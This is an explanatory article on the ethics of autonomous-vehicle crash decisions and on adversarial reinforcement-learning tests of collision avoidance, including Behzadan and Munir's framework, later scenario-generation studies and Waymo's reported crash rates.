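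Paulo and Kirchmair offer a way to use public preferences without simply copying them. Hölzer explains that they support a policy more strongly the better it fits both public opinion and established moral theories, and turn to human rights when the result is unclear. The result is unclear for age, for example. The Moral Machine's visitors favoured the young, but 61% of people in one of Bigman and Gray's studies preferred to treat all ages equally. Utilitarians have a reason to favour the young, who have more years left to live, while Kantians reject any distinction by personal features. The decision then rests on the human right to equality, so the car should ignore age.

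Paulo and Kirchmair are more confident about saving the larger group. They cite Bigman and Gray's second study for the claim that 81.6% of people still prefer this when they can choose equal treatment. Hölzer thinks they reversed the figures and that 81.6% chose equal treatment. His reading is hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's own report that the second study's results differed substantially from the first's only on whether to favour people who obey the law. In the first study, saving more people was the only preference that held when people could choose equal treatment.

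Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to put human life first and forbids it to weigh one life against another based on personal characteristics. A carmaker there therefore could not use the personal details in TrolleyMod's records to decide whom to hit, even if every driver in the experiment had made the same choice.

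## Training an adversarial driver to test collision avoidance

In their collision paper, Behzadan and Munir measure the software of one car, the vehicle under test, by training a driver to attack it. This driver, the adversarial agent, is a neural network that learns through reinforcement learning to bring the car into a crash or some other unsafe state.

### Why random and scripted tests miss crashes

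A driver's fatal mistake often comes some time before the crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs about 56 metres to stop. If it is 40 metres from a stationary lorry and has no room to swerve, it is already in an inevitable collision state. Even under full braking, it will hit the lorry a little more than a second and a half later. A good test has to find the situations in which the software lets the car get into such a state.

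These situations differ from one system to another. A car that brakes for everything may be easy to hit from behind, while one that swerves readily may be easy to push off the road. This is why Behzadan and Munir distrust random and scripted tests. Engineers can also use reachability analysis, which tries to calculate every state that could lead to a collision. Behzadan and Munir object that this takes a lot of computing and still gives no firm guarantee about where safe operation ends.

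An adversarial agent learns from the way a particular car reacts, so a tester can use the same procedure whether the car runs on hand-written rules or a neural network. The framework has four components: a simulator, an objective for the agent, a deep RL algorithm and a set of metrics. Behzadan and Munir require only that the simulator let an outside program read the state of the scene, control the cars, and set the simulator's pace so that the time the agent spends computing does not count as driving time. The simulators they suggest include CARLA, on which Behzadan's team built TrolleyMod.

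### Three objectives for the agent

The simplest objective is a direct collision with the vehicle under test. In their experiment, Behzadan and Munir used the reward function

$$R_t = 200\eta - d$$

where $\eta$ is 1 if the agent has hit the vehicle under test and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the distance between the two cars. When they are 30 units apart, the agent scores −30 for that step. At 10 units it scores −10, and on contact it scores 200. The distance term matters most early in training. Without it, an agent that had never hit the other car would score 0 on every drive, and could not tell a near miss from a drive in the wrong direction.

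This formula gives a light scrape the same reward as a high-speed crash. It also rewards the agent for ramming the other car when no driver could have avoided the crash.

The second objective is an induced collision, in which the agent makes the vehicle under test hit something else, such as a barrier or a third car. The reward function is

$$R_t = C_T\eta_T - d - C_{adv}\eta_{adv}$$

where $\eta_T$ and $\eta_{adv}$ are 1 if the vehicle under test and the agent, respectively, have hit anything. Suppose $C_T$ is 200 and $C_{adv}$ is 500. If the agent forces the other car into a barrier from 10 units away, it scores 190. If it rams the car itself, both cars have collided and it scores −300. With a $C_{adv}$ of only 50, ramming would score 150, and the agent might settle for that because it is easier. A researcher who wants the agent to stay out of the crash should therefore set $C_{adv}$ well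 above $C_T$.

The third objective is trajectory manipulation, where the agent uses the other car's own avoidance manoeuvres to control where it goes. For example, it might crowd the car until it moves into an exit lane. The reward function is

$$R_t = -d - d'$$

where $d'$ is the distance between the vehicle under test and the place where the agent wants it to be at that moment. The best possible score is 0, when the car is exactly where the agent wants it and the agent is right beside it. Nothing in the formula penalises contact, so the agent might learn to shove the car. To study manipulation by threat alone, a researcher would have to add a collision penalty.

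### How the agent learns and what the tester measures

Behzadan and Munir used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) because steering, acceleration and braking can each take any value within a range. Some other deep RL algorithms choose from a list of separate actions, which soon becomes unmanageable. Just 20 settings for each of the three controls make 8,000 combinations. In DDPG, one neural network chooses the controls and a second predicts the total reward that will follow. Training adjusts the first network towards controls with higher predicted rewards. To make the agent try new actions, they added random noise in which each value is close to the one before, so that the car holds an unusual course for a while instead of twitching.

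They take one set of metrics from training. If the agent learns a successful attack in only a few episodes, or practice drives, they treat this as a sign of poor resilience because the weakness was easy to find. Once the agent has learned, they measure how long or how far the vehicle under test drives before it is damaged, and a short time indicates poor robustness. Damage to the agent's own car counts in favour of the vehicle under test, because it means the attack also harms the attacker. They also propose adding more vehicles until the system stops being safe, to test for the kind of failure they describe in TCAS, the aircraft system that became unreliable in crowded airspace.

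### Two drivers on a race track

For their case study, Behzadan and Munir chose direct collision as the objective and TORCS, a car-racing simulator, as the environment. They tested two drivers. The first was Olethros, which comes with TORCS and which they describe as using model-predictive control. Such a controller repeatedly predicts where its possible manoeuvres would lead and picks the best one. The second used a policy learned by deep RL and could sense the distances to its opponents. Several of the simulator's other built-in drivers shared the track.

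| Average over 100 runs | Model-predictive driver | Deep-RL driver |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes to convergence | 470 | 890 |
| Optimal return (total reward) | 13,900 | 15,400 |
| Simulated time to collision | 22.44 s | 51.31 s |

The agent needed nearly twice as many episodes to learn to hit the deep-RL driver and, once trained, took more than twice as long to cause a collision. Behzadan and Munir conclude that the deep-RL driver is more resilient to direct collisions in this environment.

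Behzadan and Munir also call the deep-RL driver less robust, because the agent earned a higher total reward against it. This is confusing, since their own list of metrics ties robustness to the time before damage, and the deep-RL driver did better by that measure. The totals are also hard to explain. A single step can earn at most 200, so a return of 13,900 requires at least 70 steps with a collision reward, and 15,400 requires at least 77. If each drive had ended at the first collision, the return could not have exceeded 200. Behzadan and Munir do not explain this, but the agent may have stayed pressed against the other car or hit it repeatedly, or the figure may not be the total for one drive. If the extra reward came from contact after the first crash, it is weak evidence about how well either driver avoids crashing.

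The finding on time to collision is easier to interpret, but we can't tell how reliable it is. Behzadan and Munir write that repeated measurements are necessary because training is partly random, yet they report only averages. The deep-RL driver may have lasted longer nearly every time, or a few very long drives may have raised its average. They also don't say whether the 100 runs involved 100 separately trained agents, which would be much stronger evidence than 100 drives by one agent.

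Both results come from one simulator setup, and racing drivers may behave very differently from cars in city traffic. The agent's neural network also had the same architecture as the deep-RL driver's, so the agent might share some of that driver's limitations, and another design might have exposed the driver's failures sooner. Behzadan and Munir had a good reason to use one design of agent against both drivers, because different designs can give different results. They could have checked whether the design mattered by repeating the comparison with several kinds of agent.

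They also state that training is "guaranteed to converge if the objective is reachable", but offer no proof. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) provides evidence against this as a general claim about deep RL. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained an agent to crash a simulated AV by controlling the eight nearest cars. With ordinary deep RL, the agent made no progress from the start. Crashes were reachable, because a modified version learned to cause them by training only on moments when a crash was a real possibility, which meant discarding 99.3% of the steps. In both versions the agent earned a reward only when the AV crashed, so a distance term like Behzadan and Munir's might have helped the ordinary one.

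The 22 and 51 seconds are what these particular agents achieved, and they may not be the worst case, because a better agent might cause a crash sooner. If an agent never caused a crash, the car might be safe or the agent might just be a poor learner.

### From possible crashes to likely ones

Even a perfect agent's results would not show how often real drivers make the manoeuvres it uses. Suppose an agent defeats one car in 22 seconds with a manoeuvre that real drivers make once in 100 million miles, and another in 51 seconds with one they make once in a million miles. (These frequencies are invented.) If each manoeuvre always causes a crash, the second car will have 100 times as many of these crashes in ordinary traffic, although it did better in the test. Behzadan's standard for AVs, from his Unite.AI interview, concerns how often they make errors and how much harm those errors do. His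 framework includes damage among its possible metrics but has no measure of how often a crash would happen on the road.

Other researchers have since tried to connect adversarial tests to real driving. In *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Sun, Feng and colleagues used about three million data points from real highway driving to estimate how likely people are to take each action in each situation. When the surrounding cars followed these probabilities, the simulated AV's crash frequency was about one in a million. They then trained an RL agent to control the nearest car, and the frequency rose to 0.286. They describe this as about three million times more crashes, but by their own figures it is about 286,000 times more.

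In most of the crashes, the AV was driving straight ahead and the other car drove into it. An engineer would learn little from these. Sun and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent could take only actions that real drivers had taken in the same situation. The crashes were then mostly sudden cut-ins, or two cars moving into the same lane at once. The second kind showed that the AV was poor at avoiding cars beside it during a lane change, a fault that an engineer could fix. But the agent could still choose an action that one driver had taken once as freely as one that drivers take every day.

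Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, argue that unnatural crashes lead to misleading safety reports. They reward their agent for driving like a human as well as for being dangerous. Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, start with recordings of real traffic in which nobody crashed and alter one driver's behaviour until there is a collision, while keeping that behaviour likely under a learned model of driving. In one example, a driver takes a right turn too wide and hits traffic stopped in the oncoming lane. People do make this mistake, but a stopped car can do little about it, so a realistic crash is not necessarily one that better software would have avoided.

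Feng and colleagues went further and estimated how often an AV would crash. They filled the simulation with dangerous driving and then corrected for having done so, using a statistical method called importance sampling:

$$P(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is everything that happens in a drive, $p(x)$ is its probability in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test. The term $\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}$ is 1 if the AV crashes and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over test drives. Suppose a certain cut-in happens in one ordinary drive in 10,000, but the tester makes it happen in one test drive in 10. If everything else is equally likely in both, each crash it causes counts as 0.001 of a crash.

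In Feng and colleagues' basic experiment, on a simulated two-lane highway, the AV crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 test drives, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. A test crash therefore had to count, on average, as about 1/20,000 of an ordinary one. After this correction, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed to within the precision of the experiment. To reach a set level of precision, they needed about 91,000 test drives instead of 190 million ordinary ones. They also tested a real car on two closed tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic.

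The estimate can be no more accurate than the model of ordinary traffic it relies on. It would also miss most deliberate attacks. Records of normal driving contain few people, if any, who are trying to cause a crash, so an attack would barely affect the estimate even if it worked every time. But an attacker who knows that a manoeuvre works can repeat it at will. Behzadan and Munir's kind of test is better suited to that threat, provided the agent can do only what a real attacker could.

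Researchers still use RL to look for failures without estimating how common they are. *Autonomous Vehicle Design Conformity Validation in Simulation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Eleffendi and Akbas, 2025) cites Behzadan and Munir's framework and uses a similar collision reward. The agent drove in front of a car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Eleffendi and Akbas penalised the agent for driving backward, since it could otherwise have reversed into the car behind. In one run, the agent sped up, which led the other car to speed up too. The agent then braked, causing a crash after 15 seconds. When the agent's car started fast and far ahead, it seemed unable to cause a crash within the 60-second limit used in training, but when Eleffendi and Akbas let that simulation run longer, the cars crashed at 74 seconds.

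In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to make other cars crash while staying safe itself, a task close to Behzadan and Munir's induced collision. They compared RL with a method that samples many scenarios and concentrates on the most promising kinds. On a multi-lane highway, RL found about 155 failures in 1,000 samples and the sampling method found 118. In a single-lane column of cars, RL found 104 and sampling found 528. Each RL simulation also took at least twice as long, so sampling found failures faster even on the highway. Behzadan and Munir were criticising cruder kinds of random testing, but these results suggest that a trained opponent is not always the best way to find crashes. Comparing the averages could easily mislead, however, because RL's count for the column had a standard deviation of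 49 over four repetitions, almost half its average.

### Crash rates on public roads

Evidence on whether AVs meet Behzadan's standard has to come from real traffic. The most recent figures are from Waymo itself and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.01 crashes causing death or serious injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 0.21 for human drivers. The rate of crashes with any reported injury was 0.67 for Waymo and an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Waymo estimated the human rates from police records and adjusted them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusted the human rate for any-injury crashes to include unreported ones.

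The 68% reduction mentioned earlier comes from an independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covered far less driving, about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, the rates were 0.28 and 1.49, a reduction of 81%.

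The two studies found similar reductions in injury crashes but different crash rates. Waymo's estimate for human drivers is about two and a half times that of Teoh and colleagues, and its rate for its own cars is higher by almost the same factor. This is partly because Waymo added an allowance for unreported human crashes, while Teoh and colleagues left out Waymo crashes that they thought nobody would have reported. The percentage reduction is therefore more trustworthy than either pair of rates.

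Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. But Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which empty cars can't explain. On this evidence, Waymo's cars meet both of Behzadan's conditions on city streets, though neither comparison includes freeways.

Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for other robotaxi companies' cars. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by IIHS, the insurance institute that ran the independent study.
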